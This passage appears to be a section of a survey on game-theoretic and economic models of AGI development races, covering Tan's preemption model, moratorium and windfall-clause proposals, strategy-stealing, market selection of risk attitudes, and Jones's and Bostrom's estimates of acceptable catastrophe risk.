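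In this model, a more careful team reduces the danger, provided it wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, starts from a bleaker assumption, that two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence and each expects the other to go ahead.

Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of the prize, S the follower's share of it, I the leader's investment and D the cost of a catastrophe to each player. The AI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The expected payoffs are:

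Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two payoffs. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). This threshold does not depend on D, so a catastrophe ten times as bad would not make either player hold back.

The leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which still depends on D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

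Suppose the investment is 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets nothing. Leading beats following if the prize is above 12.5, but the leader can expect a net gain from deploying only if the prize is above 62.5. With a prize of 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower expects to lose 40, so both try to lead. The table shows what happens as the catastrophe gets worse.

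| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Leading beats following above | Worthwhile for the leader above | Worthwhile for both together above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 212.5 |

Tan assumes that both players assign the same harm, D, to the catastrophe and leaves the unequal case for later work. The two values needn't match, though, because each player's D cancels out when that player compares its options. On these assumptions, a cautious player who puts the harm at 20,000 has the same threshold for deploying as a reckless one who puts it at 20.

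The race becomes more dangerous when a player believes it is more careful than its rival. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, leading also appears to reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. With D at 200, that reduction is worth 20, more than the investment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless. This "saviour premium" grows with D, so the player most afraid of catastrophe has the strongest reason to hurry. Both players may believe their own AI is safer, though at most one can be right. Tan concludes that a limited disaster serving as a warning might speed up the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

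These results depend on the disaster falling on every rival. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which a disaster takes away only the risk-takers' winnings, and the loss is also private in the game used in the experiment *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). If the loss in the example were private, a follower would expect zero instead of −40, and nobody would deploy for a prize below 62.5.

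### Charging the leader or sharing the prize

Since the problem comes from a loss that both players bear equally, one remedy is to add a liability that only the leader bears. Tan shows that this liability has to be 2D to delay deployment until it is worthwhile for the two players together. Economists would normally charge a polluter only for the damage to others, which here is D. In a race, the charge must also cover the leader's own loss, because that loss doesn't affect its decision either. With a hundred players, the liability would have to be 100D.

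Nobody could collect such a sum after a disaster, so the proposal is for the leader to deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if it deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster follows. The deposit would thus put a financially backed limit on risk. It could also be smaller than the formula suggests. In the equations, the leader pays only if its AI proves unsafe, which in the example means a 20% chance of losing 400. Losing 80 for certain would have the same effect. Even so, Tan accepts that no actor could post collateral on the scale of global ruin and that a smaller deposit would only narrow the suicide region. A leader that expected total dominance might still deploy and forfeit the deposit.

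The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were guaranteed half of it, no one would have a reason to come first. A little less than half is enough to close the gap completely, and the required share rises with D, the harm a catastrophe would cause. In the example, it is 40% when D is 100, 44% when D is 200 and 47% when D is 400.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found a similar effect in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. If companies value the causes that would receive the money as much as their own profits, pledging half the prize halves enmity. In the earlier table, that would reduce the risk for two teams who know everything from 42% to 23%. Companies also gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. The weak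 point is that they might not believe one another's promises, because a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

Sharing the prize suits principals who want to preserve their present share unusually well. A principal who is sure of keeping roughly that share, whoever builds the technology, has much less to fear from coming second.

### Models in which restraint holds

In other models, the fear of catastrophe has more influence. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that can each develop the technology carefully or accelerate. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first, but a careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

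Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 20%. If both countries are careful, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 84 − c, so it has no reason to accelerate if c is above 24. In general, careful development is stable when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). The cost only has to exceed the part of the advantage of being first that a country can expect to gain by accelerating, which here is 24 out of 80.

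Below that level, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both are careful and one in which both accelerate. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

The second outcome remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. If the other country is already accelerating, a country expects 36 − c if it is careful and 60 − c if it accelerates. Because c is subtracted from both payoffs, it doesn't affect the choice, as in Tan's model. In both papers, a player does better to race once its rival is racing.

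Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds, with some return on investment before anyone succeeds. Restraint can then hold even if c is too low to sustain it in a single round. If c is 14 and there is a 90% chance each round that nobody succeeds, careful development is stable as long as it earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating would. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side accelerates, but the threat works only if they can detect the other side's acceleration.

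In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest would lead two states to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and the harm from a catastrophe is C. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that pauses is slower but safe, and it may still win.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for C when two evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all race and there is little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other doesn't. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

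When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, this happens for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, and the catastrophe risk is roughly 6%. The two states fear catastrophe equally, but the laggard races because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race as a problem of trust, in which states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that taking into account existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

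### Changing one player's valuation of ruin

These models mostly assume that the players dread catastrophe equally. An example that follows the set-up of a forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), shows what can happen if one of them dreads it less. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to race or wait. Winning safely is worth 10, losing to a safe winner is worth −10, and whoever wins has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and if neither races, nothing changes.

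A values a catastrophe at −200. The table gives B's expected payoffs for two different valuations.

| Choices | A's payoff | B's payoff if ruin is −200 | B's payoff if ruin is −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | −11 | −29 | −14 |
| Only B races | −29 | −11 | 4 |
| Both race | −20 | −20 | −5 |

If B values ruin as A does, neither gains by racing while the other waits, so both can safely wait. If B values ruin at −50, it gains 4 by racing alone and also does better by racing if A races, so it will race. A's preferences haven't changed, but it now gets −29 by waiting and −20 by racing, so it races too.

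The earlier formula for risk tolerance, g/(g + L), gives the same answer. A will accept a risk of up to 10/210, or 4.8%, for the gain from winning. B's limit is 4.8% in one case and 16.7% in the other, so the actual risk of 10% is above B's limit in the first case and below it in the second. A ends up taking part in a gamble with about twice the risk it would accept. As the post points out, how much the players mind losing does not affect these limits, so fear of a rival's victory cannot by itself make a cautious player the first to race.

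The bolder B also does badly, getting −5 when it would have had 0 if both had waited. It would therefore benefit from a limit that bound both of them, unlike Weitzman's free driver, who loses by joining. B would still be tempted to break the limit, because racing alone is worth 4. Two players like A would need only to check that the other was waiting, but B would have to face a penalty for racing. If B valued ruin at only −20 and didn't mind losing, it would reject the limit altogether, because a race between the two would be worth 2.5 to it, more than waiting.

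### Where the disagreement comes from

In most of these models, it matters how much worse catastrophe is than losing. The older model can already represent a catastrophe that costs more than victory is worth, though Roussel and colleagues present this as an innovation, because only the relative values of winning, losing and catastrophe matter. Its enmity is equivalent to W/(1 + C), so if catastrophe is nine times as bad as a winner-takes-all victory is good, enmity is 0.1. With five teams who know everything and μ = 2, the chance of disaster then falls from 67% to about 12%.

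Real decision-makers may not see ruin as that much worse than losing the race. A commenter on the forum post suggested that a leader might view winning as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

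A second source of disagreement is whether one side lowers the total risk by waiting. It doesn't in Tan's model, because the follower faces the same danger whoever leads, but it does in the moratorium model, because a state that pauses has some chance of winning safely. In that model, when the states are evenly matched, one pausing alone reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. The effect would be larger if each racer added a separate danger, as in the survival formula. In the example with A and B, two independent risks of 10% would combine to 19%. Racing against B would then be worth −38 to A, so A would prefer to wait and accept −29. B would race alone, and the risk would stay at 10%.

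Finally, Tan explains the difference from Abraham and colleagues by saying they describe a choice made before the race starts, while his players are already in it. But a player already in the race may still be unsure what its rival will do. If the follower in his example expected its rival to deploy only half the time when given the chance, and nothing happened otherwise, its expected loss from waiting would be 20 instead of 40. Deploying first would then be worthwhile only for a prize above 37.5, up from 12.5. That threshold would also rise with D, the loss from a catastrophe, which cancels completely only if the rival is certain to deploy.

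Whether the United States and China have reached that point is disputed. Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear that they are racing at all. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, note that Washington has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, and find little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that China might start racing if it came to believe American claims that a race is under way. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the early stages of a race by showing that a rival was years away. Near the end, it might instead lead the side that was behind to conclude that it had to act at once.

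### What the models take for granted

All of these papers assume, without testing it, that taking care slows development. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that haste might instead slow a country down by causing small accidents and a public backlash. They also assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, although two might be more dangerous than one. Tan's result relies on the follower getting almost nothing, which is a forecast about a technology that nobody has deployed yet.

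Most of the models have two players, each a country with a single set of preferences. Tan argues that the cancellation would still occur with more players, while Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would be rational in fewer situations if more states were racing. They also point out that a government facing an election may make choices that don't serve the country's long-term interest.

The numbers are mostly illustrative. The 15% risk in the moratorium model is a judgement drawn from surveys of AI researchers, and its authors caution that such surveys are very uncertain. They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about AI has grown since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. But the thresholds depend on the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, and governments may have raised their estimates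 of both.

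## How recklessness can win influence from cautious actors

In race models, principals accept danger to compete for a prize, but willingness to accept danger may itself bring influence. A principal that takes risks others refuse may grow faster, or win concessions from those who fear what it might do next. Cautious principals could then lose part of their share of influence even if no catastrophe happened.

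### Two exceptions to strategy-stealing

Strategy-stealing is the idea that a group can match whatever a similarly sized rival does to gain influence. Christiano's post on the subject lists eleven ways this idea could fail, including recklessness. An actor who doesn't care whether the world survives can use productive but risky strategies that a cautious actor cannot copy. It might also make commitments that strengthen its bargaining position but risk losing part of the future for everyone.

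Christiano thought this was a minor problem, because causing extinction by trying to kill everyone seems much easier than causing it by accident. Wei Dai replied that some people do want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and Christiano agreed that they would have a similar advantage. But Christiano was comparing one deliberate attempt with one accident. Far more people take risks for profit than want everyone dead, and their small risks add up.

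Bargaining is another exception. Suppose people with one set of values hold 99% of the world's influence, and people with different values hold 1%. The small group might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The large group can't make the same threat. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal.

Whether such a threat works depends on how likely the small group is to carry it out. Giving in leaves the large group with 50%, while refusing leaves it with 99% unless the small group carries out its threat. If the large group cares only about its expected share, it should give in only if it thinks the chance of destruction is above 49%. If the small group asked for only 10% of everything, the large group should give in at any chance above 9%. Modest demands are therefore easier to enforce, and a successful blackmailer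 could make another demand later.

Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to work with. Christiano also noted that a majority, instead of copying a minority, can stop it from doing something bad.

### A game that the cautious player loses

In April 2026, Wei Dai described a game in which a cautious player loses although nobody takes a risk. A and B compete for a prize that only one can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and ruin, in which both lose, at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0, the same as ruin.

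A moves first. It can surrender, which gives B the prize, press a button that has a 60% chance of making A the winner and a 40% chance of ruining both, or pass. If A passes, B has the same three options, except that the button can make B the winner instead of A. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

If A passes, B can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing, so B will press. A can work this out in advance. Pressing would give A 1.8, passing would give it 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and surrendering would give it 2, so A surrenders.

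B gets the whole prize without touching the button. The table shows what would happen if the players had different attitudes to losing.

| A's value for B's victory | B's value for A's victory | What happens | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Both pass | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | A surrenders | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 2 | A presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | A presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |

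Hating to lose doubles B's chance of winning, from 50% to 100%. B wins peacefully only because A moves first and can concede in time. If A is the one who hates losing, it presses immediately, before B can surrender.

The chance of ruin also has to fall within a fairly narrow range. If the button had more than a 50% chance of ruining both players, B would rather pass, so A could safely pass too. If the chance were below a third, A would do better to press the button itself than to surrender. B wins without a gamble only when the chance is between those limits. The game shows that a reckless actor can take influence from a cautious rival, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

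### Whether the long-run contest has a fixed total

Taylor's theorem about coalitions assumes that the game is constant-sum, meaning that the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Wei Dai pointed out that the button game breaks this assumption and argued that the real world does too, particularly in technological races. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in part. Greenblatt thought that if alignment were almost completely solved, the contest would be close to constant-sum for people who care mainly about the long run, because they mostly want resources and the long-run supply is nearly fixed.

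Greenblatt accepted a few exceptions, including vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. In another discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that someone could trigger something like it at about 40%.

Wei Dai thought the exceptions were much larger. Wars could destroy a good part of what people hope to divide, and even if no war happened, its mere possibility would let some actors make threats that altruistic ones could not copy. Rivals might also burn resources in a race to settle space. To illustrate this, Dai imagined two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends some of its holdings on the race and gets a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

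0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

A does best to spend until the gain from spending a little more only equals the extra amount spent. Since the players are identical, each spends 0.25, half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without a race, each would have had 1.

Greenblatt doubted that a real race would be this wasteful, because sending probes at close to the maximum speed might take only a tiny fraction of the available resources. Another participant agreed that going slightly faster would bring little advantage. Dai answered that players could still gain by sending more ships. Greenblatt admitted to not having studied the question seriously, and nobody settled the physics.

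The race leaves each player with half of what remains, so it destroys value without changing anyone's share. In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people often confuse this kind of waste with failures of strategy-stealing. Everyone has a reason to agree to stop competing when competition makes everyone worse off, but agreement is much harder when one side has values that give it an advantage and does not want to stop.

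Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. In Dai's model, if B becomes a little like a locust and stops caring about what it already owns, it spends its entire 0.5 on the race. A's best response is to spend about 0.21, which leaves it with 0.59 in total, compared with 0.75 against an ordinary rival. B gets 71% of the second galaxy and ends up with 55% of the remaining resources.

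Carlsmith also lists more ordinary disadvantages of good values. They might forbid lying or cruelty, or require their holders to protect fragile human beings. Agents who reflect less or take less care might also get ahead, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards. When an audience member objected that many of these handicaps could equally affect bad values, Carlsmith conceded that the argument was slightly unfair because it let him choose the rival. Good values only have to beat the competitors that actually appear.

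### Private ruin and shared ruin

A bold principal can also gain influence without threatening anyone, by growing faster. Suppose cautious principals hold 99% of the world's resources and grow by 5% a year. A bold principal holds the other 1% and grows by 10% a year, but each year it has a 2% chance of ruin.

The bold principal has a 36% chance of avoiding ruin for fifty years. If ruin is a private loss, the bold principal has probably disappeared by then, leaving the cautious principals with everything. If ruin is a shared catastrophe, probably no one survives, but whenever the cautious principals do survive, the bold one does too, with about 9% of the world's resources.

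The table shows how this develops. In the last two columns, a world that ends counts as a share of zero.

| Years | Chance of no ruin | Bold principal's share if there is no ruin | Cautious principals' expected share if ruin is private | Cautious principals' expected share if ruin is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.6% | 98.7% | 80% |
| 25 | 60% | 3.1% | 98.1% | 58% |
| 50 | 36% | 9.4% | 96.6% | 33% |
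| 100 | 13% | 51% | 93% | 6% |

For the first fifty years, catastrophe is a bigger problem for the cautious principals than losing influence. Nearly two thirds of worlds don't survive that period, and in those that do, the cautious principals' share of influence falls from 99% to about 91%. After a century, the bold principal holds a majority in any surviving world.

A risk-tolerant actor's record would also be misleading. Anyone alive to judge it would see decades of fast growth and no disaster, which looks like evidence of good judgement. Investors and voters might then conclude that the cautious principals had worried needlessly, and some of those principals might start to take similar risks.

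### Which attitudes to risk survive

Economists have studied a related question about which traders end up with the wealth in a market. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that attitudes to risk make no difference when markets are complete, meaning that traders can insure against or bet on every possible event. Only patience and the accuracy of traders' beliefs decide who survives. When markets are incomplete, attitudes to risk can matter too.

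A companion paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), gives the rule for a simple case. Each trader has a survival index of

log β − I,

where β measures patience and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually vanishes. Suppose one trader knows that a coin is fair and has a β of 0.95, while another thinks it lands heads 60% of the time but has a β of 0.98. Their indices are about −0.051 and −0.041, so the mistaken trader wins through patience.

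When two traders are equally patient, though, the one with less accurate beliefs tends to lose wealth relative to the other. In the paper's main example, a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, and one trader puts the chance at 0.1%. That trader's wealth would typically fall by about 14% a year relative to an accurate rival's. A market could therefore remove the overoptimistic principals who cause the unilateralist's curse, as long as traders could survive the disaster and collect on their bets.

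No trader can collect on a bet that the world will end. The optimist would gain about 5% on the accurate trader in every year without a disaster, and would never have to pay the heavy loss that should cancel those gains. A sensible pessimist would refuse such a bet, and the optimist's error would then cost the optimist nothing. The model also assumes that the total supply of goods stays between two fixed positive limits. A shared catastrophe would push supply below the lower limit, and the steady growth in the fifty-year example pushes it above the upper one. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if the upper limit rises too quickly.

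Risk attitudes matter in some other models. Massari found that they affect survival in an economy that drops the usual assumption of finitely many traders, and that the market sometimes selects against traders with correct beliefs. A high average return doesn't guarantee survival either. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), a survey by Blume and Easley, describes work by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise their expected dividends almost certainly fail in the end, while firms following other rules have some chance of lasting forever.

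Compounding explains why. Suppose a player wins an even-money bet 60% of the time. If they stake a fifth of their wealth each round, it typically grows by about 2% a round. Staking two fifths gives a higher average return, but their typical wealth slowly shrinks because large losses are hard to make up. Logarithmic utility, which treats every doubling of wealth as equally valuable, gives the best stake for long-run growth. According to Sinn (2003), populations with any other preference almost certainly vanish relative to those that have it.

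That applies to risks that strike a whole population together. When individuals face separate risks, their luck averages out. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that evolution in a changing environment favours individuals who are less averse to separate risks than to risks everyone faces at once. According to Heller and Nehama's summary of the literature, maximising long-run growth means using logarithmic utility for common risks and the simple average for separate ones.

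In the fifty-year example, suppose a thousand small gamblers split the bold principal's 1% share, and each faces an independent 2% annual risk of ruin. About 640 of them would fail, but the others would grow so much that the group's share would rise to around 3.6%. If the gamblers instead shared a 2% annual risk of a single accident that ruined all of them and nobody else, the group would probably be gone after fifty years. Selection works against taking this kind of shared risk because people who avoided it survive and take the gamblers' place.

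A shared catastrophe doesn't put reckless actors at a disadvantage, because it kills the cautious too. In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins describes a population that either doubles every year or falls to zero. If everyone dies, no one's preferences matter any more, so evolution depends only on the history in which the population kept doubling. By the same logic, selection would favour principals who do well when the world survives, however likely their behaviour is to end it.

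Even when losses are private, competition does not always reward boldness. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) compares a player who always scores 1 with one who scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1. In a contest between the two, the steady player wins two times in three. But if the riskier player faces nine steady players, it wins a third of the time, more than three times the one-in-ten chance it would have if all ten were equally likely to win.

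Dekel and Scotchmer found that evolution favours risk-takers when many large groups each hold their own contest, but generally doesn't when the groups are small. The case for risk-taking is also weaker in a single contest across the whole population than in large separate groups. A race between a handful of AI companies might therefore reward risk-taking less than a contest between hundreds.

### Bargaining and commitment

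Greenblatt thought rivals could probably negotiate their way out of a wasteful race, especially since locust-like values seem unlikely. A forum post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes cases in which everyone prefers the same alternative from cases in which the parties want different agreements. Better technology may help parties reach an outcome they all want, but it doesn't obviously help when they want different outcomes, because the obstacle is then the other party.

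More capable AI negotiators could still fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) warns that AI systems acting for people may each aim for a different good agreement and end up with none. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* considers two agents who can trade or fight a war that would hurt both. Each may still accept some risk of war to get better terms. The paper proposes that both adopt special bargaining strategies, which guarantee that each does at least as well as under the trade it likes least.

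Avoiding war would be a large gain, but the guarantee doesn't protect anyone's share, because a cautious party might still get the trade it likes least. In the button game, bargaining can't remove any more waste once A has surrendered, because the world is already safe and B has everything it wants.

A might do better if it could permanently give up the option to surrender in advance. Its best remaining choice would then be to press the button, which would leave B with nothing. B would therefore have a reason to agree that both should give up their buttons, since it would expect 1.5 from an even contest. A would expect 2.5 from that contest, more than the 2 it gets by surrendering.

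A cautious principal that used such a commitment to protect its share would create the kind of risk it wanted to avoid. If B didn't believe A's commitment, or had already bound itself never to give up its button, A would press, with a 40% chance of ruin. Each side would also want to commit first, and would have little time to check what the other had done.

### Stopping the gambler

Christiano's suggestion that a majority could stop a minority is safer, if the majority can do it. If A could disable B's button before the game began, both players would pass and have an even chance of winning. B would also prefer to pass if it expected a penalty worth more than 0.5 after winning by pressing.

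However, the majority would have to find the gambler in time and collect the penalty even if the gambler had won. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that a hostile group with only 0.25% of the world's resources might have a high chance of victory if it stayed hidden and struck first. Others replied that the post already included such cases among its exceptions, but even a majority with 99% of the world's resources has little protection against a group it doesn't know about.

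Greenblatt thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, since whoever reached distant resources first could hold them with little effort. That would protect actors' shares from conquest but not from vacuum decay, which could let an actor with very few resources destroy everything unless somebody policed every place where it could happen. Greenblatt also worried that a race to launch probes would leave too little time to set up such safeguards.

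Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require considerable restraint on competition, at least against locust-like values. This might mean banning the creation of agents with such values, or limiting reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. Carlsmith found these measures frightening because they would need great foresight and control and could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Carlsmith thought it would help if only a narrow range of values gave their holders a dangerous advantage, since less control would then be needed.

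## How much catastrophe risk different actors accept

A principal that accepts risks others refuse can draw them into a race, take influence from them, or end the world for everyone. How often these outcomes occur depends on how much principals' risk tolerances differ.

### Where a gamble breaks even

Suppose a venture will either raise someone's standard of living for good or kill everyone. Let u(now) be the value of that person's life as it is and u(gain) its value if the venture succeeds, and count being dead as zero. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × u(gain) is greater than u(now), so the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is

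p = 1 − u(now)/u(gain).

This is the earlier formula for risk tolerance, g/(g + L), where the loss L is u(now) and the gain g is the difference between the two values.

Estimating how much risk someone would accept requires comparing the value of being alive with the value of being richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) started from a common estimate of the value of a life in the United States, about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That comes to $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what the average person consumes. A year of life at current consumption is therefore worth about 6, in units where a 1% rise in consumption adds 0.01.

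The other input is the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. A coefficient of 1 gives logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with 3 it adds a quarter as much. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, the value of life is 6 + ln c with a coefficient of 1, 7 − 1/c with 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) with 3.

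A tenfold increase in consumption raises the value of life from 6 to 8.3 with logarithmic utility, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the new value is 6.9 and the break-even risk is 13%. With a coefficient of 3, the break-even risk is 8%.

| Rise in consumption | Logarithmic utility | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
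| Double | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Thousandfold | 54% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 14% | 8% |

With a coefficient of 2, no amount of consumption can make life worth more than 7, so the acceptable risk never exceeds one in seven. Under logarithmic utility, which has no such ceiling, a founder who expects a thousandfold private gain from an AI company would accept a 54% risk, while a customer who expects to become twice as rich would accept 10%. If the true risk is 30%, the founder goes ahead and the customer would have refused, even though both have the same attitude to risk and the same information.

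The founder's break-even risk of 54% doesn't count anyone else's life. It would fall to 10% if the founder gave equal weight to the lives of nine other people who would gain nothing, and to about 1% with ninety-nine such people. Anyone who counts other people's lives and still accepts a high risk must therefore expect those people to gain a great deal too.

Jones pointed out that poor people have more to gain from extra consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, someone on half the average income would accept a 26% risk for a tenfold rise, someone on twice the average 6.5%, and someone on ten times the average 1.3%. By this reasoning, the people who own AI companies should be among the most cautious. If they aren't, their utility may be closer to logarithmic, or they may want things that consumption doesn't measure. Bostrom mentions glory,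 profit and influence as reasons some people might want AI sooner.

### How long a society would run the risk

Jones asked what a planner who weighed everyone's welfare equally would do. In his first model, the planner can run a powerful AI for any length of time. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption at the start, and this value rises as people get richer.

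With logarithmic utility, the planner stops after 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance that everyone dies along the way is one in three. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

Jones made up the 1% yearly risk. If the risk is 2%, the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Doubling the estimated risk therefore reduces the AI's use from forty years to none, and experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of two.

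His second model has a single risk at the start, followed by permanently faster growth. It also assumes that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, so the planner accepts less risk. With a coefficient of 2, the planner would accept a risk of at most 7%, even for unlimited consumption. That is half the 14% in the table above, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver half the benefit.

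*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) allows for extinction that comes late, for instance when an AI that has taken over the economy causes side effects nobody noticed at first. It finds that a planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all if utility has a ceiling and the risk can't be cut to zero. As in Jones's work, the answer can reverse if utility has no ceiling. Economists usually work with risk-aversion coefficients above 1, and Jones called it unappealing that a planner with logarithmic utility would risk almost anything for unlimited wealth. A planner acting for everyone therefore has a reason to reject such preferences, but an individual principal could still hold them.

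### Longer lives and later generations

Bounded utility makes people cautious because wealth has diminishing returns. In Jones's model, extra years of life don't have diminishing returns, so a lower death rate from disease offsets a risk of death from AI one for one. The table gives his break-even risks both when AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and when it doesn't.

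| What successful AI brings | Coefficient of 1.01 | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and longer lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption, more weight on the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Unlimited consumption and longer lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |
| Unlimited consumption and longer lives, more weight on the future | 99% | 91% | 91% |

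In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives much further. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where p is the risk of immediate death. This is the break-even rule with years in place of utility, and it holds for any p below 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

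The 97% limit is the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and Bostrom adds considerations that lower it. People may care less about years in the distant future. If they discount those years at 3% a year, a rate he uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit drops to about 44%. A tenth century of life may also be worth less to someone than a first. Bostrom assumes a mild version of this effect, based on studies of health choices, and without discounting it would lower the limit only to about 93%. A person who saw little value in living past 70 would have a much lower limit. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that people undervalue long lives because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

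He also considers delaying the launch while researchers make the AI safer. The best delay is then usually years, or months once the system exists and researchers can study it directly. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

The level of risk worth accepting varies from person to person. The old and the sick have less time to wait for a safer launch, and the poor have less to lose, so in narrow self-interest they should want AI sooner than the young and comfortable do. Bostrom infers that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off would go faster. But this assumes that the worst-off would receive the benefits, and his paper leaves out most questions about who would. A poor person whose life stayed the same after a successful launch would have a break-even risk of zero. Some people also reject the reasoning when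 it works in their favour. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom, wrote that he hoped to reach 65 and called the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

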